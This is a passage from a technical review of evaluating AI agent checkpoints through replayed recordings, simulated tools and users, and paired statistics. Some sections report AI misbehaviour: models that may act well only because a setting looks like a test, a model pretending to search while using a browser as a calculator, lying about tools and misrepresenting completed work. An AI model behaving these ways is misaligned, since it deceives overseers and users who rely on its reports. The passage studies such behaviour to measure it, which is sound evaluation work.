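Pooling runs removes the advantage an agent has when it alone made the recording, but some requests will still be missing. If each recorded run has a 30% chance of containing a certain request, the chance that at least one of ten runs contains it is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. For a request with a 2% chance per run, it is 18%. An agent that writes free text makes many such rare requests. Cheng and colleagues pooled about 200,000 calls from repeated runs of several models, including GPT-5.1. When they then tested GPT-5.1 on the recording, it contained only 41% of the model's calls on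 tasks without a conversation and 23% on tasks where the model also talked to a simulated user. The simulated user's replies probably led the model to search for different things each time.

Merging also works badly for tools that keep state. If checkpoint A put item X in the cart and checkpoint B put item Y there, the pooled recording contains two different cart pages for the same request, and any rule for choosing between them will give one checkpoint the wrong page.

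A checkpoint trained later starts at a disadvantage because it did not contribute calls to the pool. The evaluator can add its calls and rerun the others, but each round will produce a few new misses. It is best to set the number of rounds or an acceptable miss rate beforehand, because the evaluator may otherwise be tempted to stop when the preferred checkpoint is ahead.

### What to report

A score from a replayed test is hard to interpret without the miss rate of each checkpoint, the fallback, and the ranking under more than one rule. For the 100-task example, the report could look like this:

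| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a miss | 4% | 20% | – |
| Fallback | End the run | End the run | – |
| Score if misses count as failures | 60% | 54% | A |
| Score without each checkpoint's missed tasks | 62.5% | 67.5% | B |
| Possible range | 60–64% | 54–74% | Undecided |

It should also state which agents made the recording and when, whether anything was added to it between checkpoints, and how many responses were exact matches, near matches, generated or live. A breakdown by tool helps because coverage can be very uneven. In *GroupTravelBench*, the tool for finding places has about 86,000 stored calls, while the one for searching along a route has 259, so a checkpoint that often calls the second tool will get many more generated responses.

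If the system returns an error after a miss and logs where the first miss occurred, the evaluator can later calculate, without extra runs, what the scores would have been if that miss had ended the run or excluded the task. Measuring the effect of a nearest match, a live call or a generated response takes separate runs, because each changes what the agent does next.

If A leads under every rule, the missing responses are unlikely to explain its lead. If the rules disagree, as they do here, the evaluator should not name a winner based on only one of them. Where the tools are safe to use live, the evaluator can then run both checkpoints live, on the same day, on every task where either had a miss. In the example, that is at most 24 tasks.

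## Language models as simulated tools

Some evaluators use a language model to simulate a tool only when no recorded response matches the agent's call, as in *GroupTravelBench*, and others use one for every call. In both cases, the simulating model has to supply facts it may not have and keep track of changes that the agent's calls would have made in a real system.

### What a simulator receives

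What a simulator can get right depends on its inputs. Suppose a checkpoint puts item Y in a shopping cart and then views the cart, and in another task it looks up the registration record of netflix.com:

| The simulator receives | Viewing the cart | Looking up netflix.com |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the tool's documentation | Right format, invented contents | Right format, and the right year only if the model learned it in training |
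| Also past calls and responses | Realistic contents, possibly from another run's cart | Right if the past calls include this one |
| Also the run so far | Y, if the model takes the earlier call into account | No further help, unless the agent has already looked it up |
| Also a record of the current state | Y, if the simulator updated the record correctly | Right if the record includes the registry's data |

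The responses also have to agree with each other. If the agent makes a reservation and receives the number 4417, a later search for 4417 must find that reservation. If the agent cancels the reservation, it must disappear from the list and the room must become available again.

A real tool takes the current state s and an action a, and produces a response o and a new state s′, written (o, s′) = f(s, a). Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvSimBench* that a simulator without a state record must first infer s from the history of the run. It can then misjudge the state or misapply the tool's rules to it.

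### A model trained on API logs

The simplest simulator is a general model whose prompt contains the API's documentation and the request. But documentation rarely covers everything an API does, such as how it handles a misspelled name. To fill these gaps, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, MirrorAPI, on real API traffic.

To train MirrorAPI, the researchers had a language model invent realistic uses for each API and write matching requests, which they sent to the real services. They removed responses that contradicted the documentation and added synthetic examples, which gave them 95,272 training pairs from 7,437 APIs. They kept about 10,000 calls that had failed because of bad arguments so that MirrorAPI would learn to reject invalid requests. They also had OpenAI's o1-preview explain how an API might have produced its response.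 Training on these explanations helped slightly, even though MirrorAPI doesn't normally write any itself.

The researchers tested MirrorAPI on 600 other real calls. GPT-4o graded from 1 to 10 how well each response followed the documentation and the request. A second measure, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a simulated response shares with the real one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the BLEU score first and GPT-4o's grade second:

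| Test calls | GPT-4o as simulator | o1-preview as simulator | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls, APIs in the training data | 10–15; 3.9–4.8 | 12–16; 4.1–6.1 | 74–86; 8.6–8.8 |
| Successful calls, new APIs | 13; 5.9 | 19; 7.7 | 36; 6.9 |
| Failed calls, new APIs | 11; 2.1 | 8; 1.8 | 90; 8.3 |

Training clearly helps, but much less for successful calls to new APIs. On those calls, GPT-4o graded o1-preview higher than MirrorAPI, although MirrorAPI's responses were closer to the real ones. A grader that checks only whether a response fits the documentation can therefore score the less accurate simulator higher. A registration record with the wrong year would still score high on BLEU, because it shares nearly all its words with the correct one.

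Guo and colleagues also ran agents on 158 tasks with the real tools and with each simulator. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools, but scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were much lower. A poor simulator can therefore make a test harder as well as easier.

For their benchmark, the researchers trained MirrorAPI further on about 110,000 calls from the *StableToolBench* cache. On 200 other calls from that cache, its BLEU score was 84.9, compared with 27.1 for the general version. Since the training and test calls came from the same cache, the result applies to the kinds of calls that earlier agents made. A checkpoint that makes different kinds of calls would probably get less accurate responses, so a simulator trained on logs can have the same bias as a recording.

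Simulated tools may also fail less often than real ones, which can change which strategy scores higher. The researchers compared agents that worked straight through a task with agents that could go back and try another call. The second strategy did better in the original ToolBench experiments. With the simulator, GPT-4o succeeded on 32.0% of tasks using the first strategy and 30.9% using the second. The researchers think going back helped less because fewer calls failed.

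### Code that imitates a tool

A language model can also write a program that imitates the tool, and the evaluator then runs the program instead of the model. The program keeps its state in a file and follows fixed rules, so the same request in the same state gets the same response, as long as any clocks and random values are fixed.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, used this method for apps that need a personal account, including Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace app. They built the simulators as follows:

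1. People wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on the real service with test accounts.
2. A language model altered these calls to make them invalid, for example by leaving out a required field or combining arguments that contradict each other. The researchers ran these too and recorded the real error messages.
3. A language model read the tool's definition and the recorded calls, and wrote a Python program that behaves the same way.
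4. All the programs for one app read and change the same stored data, which has a tree structure. In Lark, for instance, a user has calendars and a calendar has events, so a program can check that a calendar exists before it adds an event.

The researchers tested the programs on 50 recorded interactions with 14 Lark tools, 25 of them successful and 25 failed. They reconstructed the state before each interaction and gave it to the simulator. The simulated tools succeeded or failed as the real ones had in 47 of the 50 cases, or 94%. A version based only on documentation matched them in 29, or 58%. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid requests, which the researchers attribute to rules that the model had made up.

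With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the better method runs from about 84% to 98%. The test also doesn't measure how well the programs maintain their state over a long run, because the researchers supplied the correct starting state each time. Agreeing on success or failure is easier than returning the right content. The average BLEU score was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the wording or data often still differed.

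Generated code has an important practical advantage over a model that writes each response afresh, because someone who finds a mistake can correct the program and rerun every checkpoint. But a program can only return data that someone has put into it. It could imitate the rules of whois_lookup perfectly and still lack the date when Netflix registered its domain. The method therefore suits calendars, messages and tickets better than web search.

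### Predicting changes of state

*EnvSimBench* tests whether a language model can predict what a tool's code would do without running it. Liu and colleagues had an agent use small simulated services written in code, such as a fund manager's records or a login system, and stored the state before and after each call. They selected 400 calls from 167 environments. For each call, the model receives the earlier state, the call and the tool's source code, and must write the tool's response and list every change to the state. A program applies the listed changes, and both the response and the resulting state must exactly match those from running the code.

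The test gives the model more information than it would have about most commercial tools, whose source code is secret. Even so, all seven models that the researchers tested had great difficulty once a call changed several things. These are the results without extended reasoning:

| Changes to the state | GPT-5.4: response correct | GPT-5.4: state correct | All seven models: state correct |
|---|---|---|---|
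| 0 | 71% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1 | 84% | 60% | 36–72% |
| 2 | 76% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 3 | 82% | 36% | 24–36% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% | 6–30% |
| 5 | 74% | 2% | 0–4% |
| 6 | 74% | 8% | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 74% | 26% | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive operations, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar, where many changes follow one pattern.

Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In one case, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that a password check should change but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. A simulator could often choose its own timestamp without harming the test. Among failures with three or more changes, 23–28% involved a value that depends on when the code runs. Many other errors were more serious. When a call should have created a new entry, such as a line in a log, the models left it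 out in 68–79% of these failures.

Training helps here too, but only with the simpler changes. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples, and it got the state right in 45.3% of all cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. In cases with five changes, it was still right only 2% of the time.

A simulator can return a correct response while storing the wrong state. With five changes, GLM-5 wrote the right response in 90% of cases and the right state in 2%, so in at least 88% of cases the agent would have received a correct confirmation for wrongly stored data. The agent cannot notice the error until it reads that data again, and a grader that checks the final state may fail the agent for the simulator's mistake.

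Simulators also report false successes. In one case the real tool rejected a request to schedule a workout, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulating the tool, wrote that the workout had been "scheduled successfully". If one checkpoint makes such invalid requests and another doesn't, a simulator that accepts them hides the difference.

Simulated tools can also refuse valid calls for invented reasons. In another case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife observations. Three models refused them because latitudes such as 38.75 were supposedly invalid, and DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled them as duplicates from within the same minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 also once returned that a task was already complete when its prompt listed the task as in progress, so supplying the correct state doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

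### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

In June 2026, OpenAI published an experiment in which the simulator had much more help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues wanted to forecast how an unreleased model would behave when OpenAI's employees used it in Codex, the company's coding agent. (The next section covers the paper's main forecasts, which continue recorded ChatGPT conversations.) A Codex run can include hundreds of tool calls that depend on outside systems, and the researchers considered it impractical to rebuild all of those systems. Connecting the new model to the live systems could have caused the damage they wanted to predict, such as a leak of sensitive information.

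They used about 120,000 recorded runs, sampled uniformly from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs. The newer GPT-5.5 continued from a recorded point, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

- The original run. The simulator could return the recorded result for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one. It could also reproduce temporary failures, which matter because unexpected tool errors often lead models to misbehave.
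- The code as it was at the time, including files that the version-control system didn't track. The simulator could execute commands in a container holding this code and return the real output, as long as the commands didn't need the network or other outside state.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which showed what a particular tool's responses usually look like.
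- Read-only access to network services and connectors, so that the simulator could look up what a call would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the researchers used another copy of GPT-5.4 as a discriminator. They gave it the shared beginning of a run and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. Over eight rounds, they alternately improved the simulator's prompt and the discriminator's.

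The discriminator mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, about the rate expected from guessing. Each aid helped when used alone, and their benefits seemed to add up.

The discriminator used the same underlying model as the simulator, so it may share the simulator's blind spots. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when a new model takes a very different path. Even with its aids, the simulator may therefore be more accurate for checkpoints that act like the one that produced the original run.

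The researchers also compared rates of misbehaviour, which are closer to what they wanted to forecast. When GPT-5.4 continued its own runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use. This is encouraging for forecasting how often a model misbehaves, but the comparison doesn't test whether the simulator would correctly rank two models by how well they complete tasks.

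### Why looking real is not enough

A discriminator can only reject a response if it detects an error. If it has no information about when Netflix registered its domain, it can't detect a record with the wrong year.

A simulator can even match the real distribution of responses and still make a comparison useless. Suppose that the code written by coding agents passes its tests 90% of the time. A simulator that ignored the code and reported a pass at random 90% of the time would match this rate exactly. But its verdict on a particular piece of code would be wrong with probability

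0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

If checkpoint A writes correct code 95% of the time and checkpoint B 85%, both would get a pass rate of 90%, which would hide the difference between them. OpenAI's simulator avoids this problem when it runs the tests in the container, but not when it has to predict an outside service's response.

An evaluator can check the simulator's correctness by hiding some stored responses from it, having it generate replacements and comparing the facts the task depends on. For the domain task, that would be the registration year, not the layout of the record. When a tool changes something, the evaluator should also compare the resulting state, since *EnvSimBench* shows how often a correct response comes with a wrong state. Hidden responses test only calls similar to those in the recording, so for read-only tools the evaluator could also send a sample of new calls to the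 live service.

### Errors over a long run

A simulator's errors add up over a long run, just as misses do. If it gets 95% of state updates right and its errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Some errors won't matter because the agent never uses the affected data. Others will lead to more errors because the simulator's earlier output becomes part of its input.

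For instance, an agent in *EnvSimBench* requested an analysis of one stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2, simulating the tool, reported that it had analysed two stocks and added a full set of invented figures for Sony to the state. In a longer run, every later response about Sony could have built on these figures. *EnvSimBench* and the fidelity test in *MCP-Persona* both prevent this by supplying the correct state before each call, so their results don't include errors that build up across calls.

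It helps to keep the state in an ordinary program instead of relying on the model to track it. The program retains every earlier change and can reject impossible changes, such as adding an event to a calendar that doesn't exist. It will still store a wrong value if that value is possible.

### The simulator's randomness

A simulator can give two checkpoints different responses to the same call. When Guo and colleagues compared real and simulated tools, they ran each agent once and repeated only the grading, so their error bars don't include variation in the agents or the simulator.

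The remedy from the previous section, storing each generated response and reusing it for every checkpoint, also preserves the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator refuses a valid booking, every checkpoint that attempts the booking will get the same refusal, and repeating the test will never show that the simulator might have accepted it if it had generated a new response.

If the budget allows, it is better to generate several independent sets of responses, freeze each one and run both checkpoints on all of them. If A leads on some sets and B on others, the result depends on what the simulator happened to write. Mistakes that the simulator makes every time would appear in every set, so finding them requires a different simulator or the real tool.

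### Agents that notice the simulation

An agent that recognises a simulated tool may behave differently from how it would in real use. This is a particular problem for safety tests, where a model might behave well only because the setting looks like a test.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used Petri, a testing program in which one language model invents a scenario and writes the tool responses for another. They showed the tested model a simulated transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. Tested models chose the simulated one only 1–14% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then had the simulator draft several versions of each step and revise them using the tested model's criticism. This raised the range to 6–26%, but the scenarios also strayed further from what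 the researchers meant to test.

These figures are much lower than OpenAI's 49.5%. Part of the gap may be because OpenAI's simulator continued real work in real code, whereas Petri's scenarios are invented from the start. But the two experiments also used different judges and materials, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Petri's transcripts also include an invented user and situation, so the results don't isolate the effect of the tool responses.

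When evaluators compare checkpoints, a newer model may be better at spotting the simulation. They can count how often each checkpoint mentions that it might be in a test, but Ahlqvist and colleagues note that a model can be aware of this without saying so. It is therefore also worth asking each checkpoint afterwards to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. If the checkpoints differ a lot in this ability, a difference in their behaviour is harder to interpret.

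### Swapping the simulated user

Many tests also use a language model to play the user, and replacing that model can change scores considerably. In *GAUGE*, a study of customer-service tests, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer and kept the agents, tasks and scoring rules the same. The average success rate fell from 32% to 21%. Scores from tests with different simulated users are therefore not comparable.

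The effect on rankings is less clear than the paper suggests. For 25 agents, it reports a correlation of 0.94 with the first simulated user and 0.93 with the second, and concludes that the order of the agents is preserved. But each correlation appears to compare two rankings made with the same simulated user, one based on a language-model judge's scores and one on actual task success. The figures therefore show that the judge works about equally well with either simulated user, but not that the same agents rank highest with both. If the second simulated user had reversed both the judge's ranking and the ranking by task success, both correlations would still be high.

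The direct test would be to correlate the agents' success rates with one simulated user with their success rates with the other. Even a high correlation could come mainly from the large differences between strong and weak agents. Bodhwani and colleagues found this pattern with their judge, which preferred the less successful agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates were less than 10 points apart, but in only 0.9% of the other pairs. Neighbouring checkpoints will usually be less than 10 points apart.

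Simulated users also differ from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The models tended to be more polite and give more information at once, which made the agent's job easier. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions.

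The main study used only one agent, so it can't show whether simulated users change the ranking of agents. The researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but they ranked the simulated users, not the agents. Those rankings, based on how closely the simulated users resembled people, were largely unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. This human check is practical when the agents' scores are far apart. For two checkpoints that differ by a point or two, it would take thousands of conversations, so a second simulated user is a more realistic check, though it can't reveal a bias that both simulated users share.

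## Comparing checkpoints on replayed inputs

After both checkpoints have run every task under the same recording and fallback, the evaluator must decide whether the difference between their results could be due to chance. This depends on how strongly the two sets of results are correlated across tasks. Sharing tasks and recordings helps because it increases this correlation.

### The variance of a difference

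Let A and B stand for the two checkpoints' average scores. If someone repeated the whole test with new tasks and new runs, both averages would change a little, and so would the gap. The variance of the gap is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two scores tend to be high or low together. If each checkpoint gets its own random set of tasks, the covariance is zero and the variances add. If both get the same tasks, an easy set raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared effect. A shared environment has the same effect. When a recorded hotel page has failed to load, both checkpoints fail the tasks that depend on it, and the gap hardly changes.

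Sharing conditions between runs changes how much the measured gap varies but not its expected value, as *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) notes for a simulator that can give two versions of a scenario the same random draws. The effect can be large. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared simulated economies with and without a universal basic income, using 22 random seeds for each. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.039 lower with the basic income. Comparing runs that had the same seed gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.052 for this reduction. Treating the runs as independent gave an interval wide enough to include an increase of 0.018.

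If the paired results have correlation ρ and similar variances, r paired runs estimate the difference between checkpoints as precisely as r/(1 − ρ) independent runs. Pairing has no benefit when ρ is zero and makes the estimate less precise when ρ is negative. The correlation could be negative if two checkpoints ran live at the same time under a shared rate limit, because each would use up quota the other needed.

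### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose checkpoint A solves 100 of 200 tasks (50%) and checkpoint B solves 112 (56%). The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for A and 0.2464 for B. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the gap, meaning the typical size of its chance error, would be

√((0.25 + 0.2464) / 200) = 0.050

The 6-point gap is then about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time.

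But both checkpoints attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task:

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 96 | 4 |
| A fails | 16 | 84 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 tasks on which the results differ. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, is

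p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,4)] / 2^20 = 0.012

The same 6-point gap is now hard to explain by chance. The covariance per task in the variance formula is 0.48 − 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.20. This reduces the standard error to 2.2 points, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors.

The probability is worth calculating exactly, as here, because the common approximation can fall on the other side of the usual 5% threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, where the approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. The threshold should also be stricter when there are many comparisons. An evaluator who tests ten new checkpoints against the old one might require p below 0.005 for each.

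The example is also rather favourable, because only 20 tasks changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's results at accuracy p. For 200 tasks at 50% accuracy, about 50 tasks would have different results. A split of 31 to 19 would give the same 6-point gap, but the p-value would be 0.12. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of tasks gained and lost along with the scores. When Smytzek and colleagues gave coding agents a diagnosis of each bug, the agents gained about 11 issues for every one they lost with one model and about 30 with another, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

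Small gaps need far more tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% threshold, a paired test needs about

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

tasks, where σ² is the variance of the difference per task. If one task in ten changes, as in the example, a 6-point gap needs about 210 tasks, a 2-point gap about 1,950 and a 1-point gap about 7,800. Without pairing, the numbers would be larger still. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number of tasks by a median factor of 2.15.

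These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Twenty tasks on one recorded website are not independent, because one bad page can affect all of them. The evaluator can account for this by treating each website as a unit when calculating the uncertainty. Kotawala compared nine pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard and found that the test was too small to separate four of the pairs, or six when the questions were grouped by subject.

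### How much of the gain comes from replay

Most of the benefit in the 200-task example could come from sharing the tasks, which doesn't require replay at all. To see why, think of each result as the sum of four parts: the checkpoint's ability, the difficulty of the task, the luck of the environment and the luck of the model's sampling. If luck and difficulty are unrelated, then per task

Cov(A, B) = Var(difficulty) + Var(environment luck)

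when both checkpoints use the same recording. If they face the same tasks on different days, only the difficulty term remains.

A single replayed comparison gives only the sum of the two terms. To separate them, the evaluator can run the same tasks again with a different recording for each checkpoint. Suppose the scores are still 50% and 56%, but B now wins 22 tasks alone and A wins 10:

| Design | Covariance per task | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
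|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks | 0 | 5.0 points | 1.2 |
| Same tasks, different recordings | 0.17 | 2.8 points | 2.1 |
| Same tasks, same recording | 0.20 | 2.2 points | 2.7 |

In this invented case, shared tasks account for 85% of the covariance and the shared recording for 15%. Replay also removes drift between test days, which the table does not include. Adding more tasks would not average out that drift.

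The environment's share can be much larger when tools are unreliable. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studied a small agent in a simulated back office with artificial tool faults, using 16 tasks, eight fault schedules per task and eight runs per schedule. The schedule explained 33–38% of the variance between runs of the same task before training and 44–53% after. If the share is 35%, giving both checkpoints the same schedule reduces the variance of their difference by 35%, so 100 pairs of runs with shared schedules are about as precise as 154 pairs with separate schedules. Most live services probably cause less variation, because the experiment was designed so that about three quarters of the runs met at least one fault.

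Sakib's schedules tie each fault to a tool, the item it acts on, and the number of times the agent has tried the call. Two checkpoints that look up the same customer therefore get the same fault, even if they do so at different points in their runs.

Identical conditions remove only part of the environment's effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) separates effects that move every model's score equally from effects that depend on the model. Only the second kind can change a ranking. For example, if a recorded page fails on the first visit and only checkpoint B has learned to reload, the recording gives B an advantage.

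### One recording is one draw

A recording preserves one set of search rankings, prices and failures out of the many that could have occurred. If that day's search results happened to suit checkpoint B, every replay will repeat the advantage. Running the checkpoints 20 times on this recording makes the result more precise, but only for that day.

Several recordings of the same tasks solve this. With N tasks, R recordings of the whole set, and K runs of each checkpoint on each recording, the variance of the average gap is approximately

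σ²(task)/N + σ²(recording)/R + σ²(task × recording)/(NR) + σ²(sampling)/(NRK)

The terms measure how much the gap varies between tasks, between whole recordings, between recordings of a single task, and between repeated runs. With only one recording, adding tasks or runs does not shrink the term for whole recordings.

The evaluator can estimate these components from the results. Suppose a checkpoint solves one task in 4 of 4 runs on the first recording, 3 of 4 on the second and 0 of 4 on the third. The average variance within a recording is 0.083, which comes from the model's sampling. The variance between the three success rates is 0.271. Sampling would produce 0.083/4 = 0.021 of this, which leaves 0.25 for the recordings, or 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 75% of the variation on this task. Three recordings of one task are far too few for a reliable figure, so in practice the evaluator would average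 over many tasks and do the same calculation with the gap between the checkpoints.

If the budget allows eight runs per checkpoint and task, eight recordings with one run each give the most precise comparison, provided that both checkpoints use the same eight recordings. By Sakib's formula, if the environment's share is 35%, eight runs in one environment count as only 8/(1 + 7 × 0.35) = 2.3 independent runs for estimating a checkpoint's average score. Four recordings with two runs each are slightly less precise but let the evaluator separate the recordings' effect from the model's. The recordings should come from different days, and each needs reference answers from its own date.

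Repeated model runs are still valuable. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, the paired gap was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each issue's results over five successive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. The benefit comes mostly from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time, which can be common. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test cases.

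### Whole runs and single steps

In whole-run replay, each checkpoint starts the task itself and may soon see different observations from the other. With prefix replay, the evaluator avoids this divergence by cutting a recorded run at some point, giving both checkpoints the part before the cut, and comparing what each does next. Both checkpoints read exactly the same text, and no responses are missing before the cut.

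Prefix replay tests only the next step from a state that another model reached, so it misses states that only the new checkpoint would reach. In the domain task, a prefix might already contain the records of amazon.com and netflix.com. The next step then shows whether the checkpoint can subtract 1994 from 1997, but not whether it would have looked up the right domains. Similarly, if a new checkpoint has learned to avoid an early mistake, prefixes that already contain the mistake can show only whether it recovers.

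*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes mock replay, which gives a new model the same recorded tool outputs throughout a recorded investigation. A report then compares the new model's observations, inferences and final verdict with the old ones. This can reveal changes in reasoning without rerunning the tools. But if the new model would have queried a different database, it still gets the old result, and agreement with the old verdict doesn't mean that either is correct.

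### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, whose tool simulator was described earlier, ran the largest published test of prefix replay as their main experiment. They wanted to predict how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave after release. They took about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and replaced the old model's last response with one written by the new model. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing hateful content. After each release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic.

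When the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, prefix replay usually predicted the direction of the change. It was right in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For example, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

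The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and prefix replay was right in all five, which gives p = 0.06 on the paired test from the 200-task example. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content, where the usual test found no failures in any model and so predicted no change, and the other two concerned violent wrongdoing. Prefix replay's advantage is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only two kinds of content.

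Prefix replay did not predict rates better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which made the old rates hard to beat. Prefix replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts across all the releases were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

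The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of such errors:

- To measure the effect of the test environment, they had GPT-5.4 respond again to prefixes from its own conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. The model and the type of conversation were the same, so any difference came from the environment.
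- To measure the effect of borrowed prefixes, they compared GPT-5.4's responses to prefixes from its own conversations with its responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2's, in the same test environment.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a sampling program that differed from the one used for ChatGPT, and they have since corrected it.

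When comparing checkpoints from prefixes, the evaluator should have the old checkpoint respond again to its own prefixes, then compare the new checkpoint's responses with these instead of the recorded ones. Otherwise, a difference between the test environment and the real one looks like a difference between checkpoints.

Borrowed prefixes matter little in these forecasts, but they may matter more for agents. The forecasts concern single chat responses. Simulating several turns brought no clear improvement in early trials, but an agent's run can have hundreds of steps. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replaced the recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024. The results were still informative for ordinary chat, but errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as misrepresenting completed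 work.

### A learning agent and its frozen twin

An agent that keeps learning while in use raises the same problems over a longer period. If its success rate rises from 50% in March to 56% in June, it may have learned something, or the tasks and services may have become easier. A frozen twin, a copy whose weights stay as they were in March, shows what would have happened without the weight updates. A fair comparison needs several things:

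1. **The same starting state.** The evaluator copies the weights, any notes or memory, the files and the state of the random-number generators. Hidden state is easy to miss. Liu and Lu rebuilt one AppWorld run in two ways that matched in printed output, database contents and verdict. The same password-reset request then wrote different data in the two copies, because their random-number generators were in different states.
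2. **The same task stream.** Both agents attempt the same tasks in the same order, each acting for itself. The evaluator scores every task before the learning agent updates on it, so that the score reflects only earlier experience.
3. **The same response rule.** Both use the same frozen recording and fallback, or separate copies of the same restored service. The evaluator should track each agent's misses over time, because a recording that favours the twin can make learning look like decline.
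4. **Separate test tasks.** At fixed intervals, the evaluator saves the learner's weights, switches learning off and runs both agents on tasks that never appear in the stream. This distinguishes a general improvement from remembered answers.
5. **Several learning runs.** The evaluator repeats the whole procedure with other task orders and random seeds.

Recent studies follow much of this protocol, though mostly with live tools or resettable environments. In *FilingLoop* (2026), a fixed agent and an evolving agent review company filings in the same batches of up to 16 tasks. The system locks both agents' scores before the evolving agent's instructions change, and the evolving agent never receives feedback based on the fixed agent's results. *FilingLoop* warns that success on later filings from the same company is not independent evidence of how the agent would handle new companies.

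The closest match is an experiment in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). It tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database, and ran each environment's tasks in five different orders. The agents made 16 attempts at a task before learning from any of them, and only these attempts counted towards the score. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. With the weights frozen, keeping records of earlier attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4%. Updating the weights as well raised it to 51.6%.

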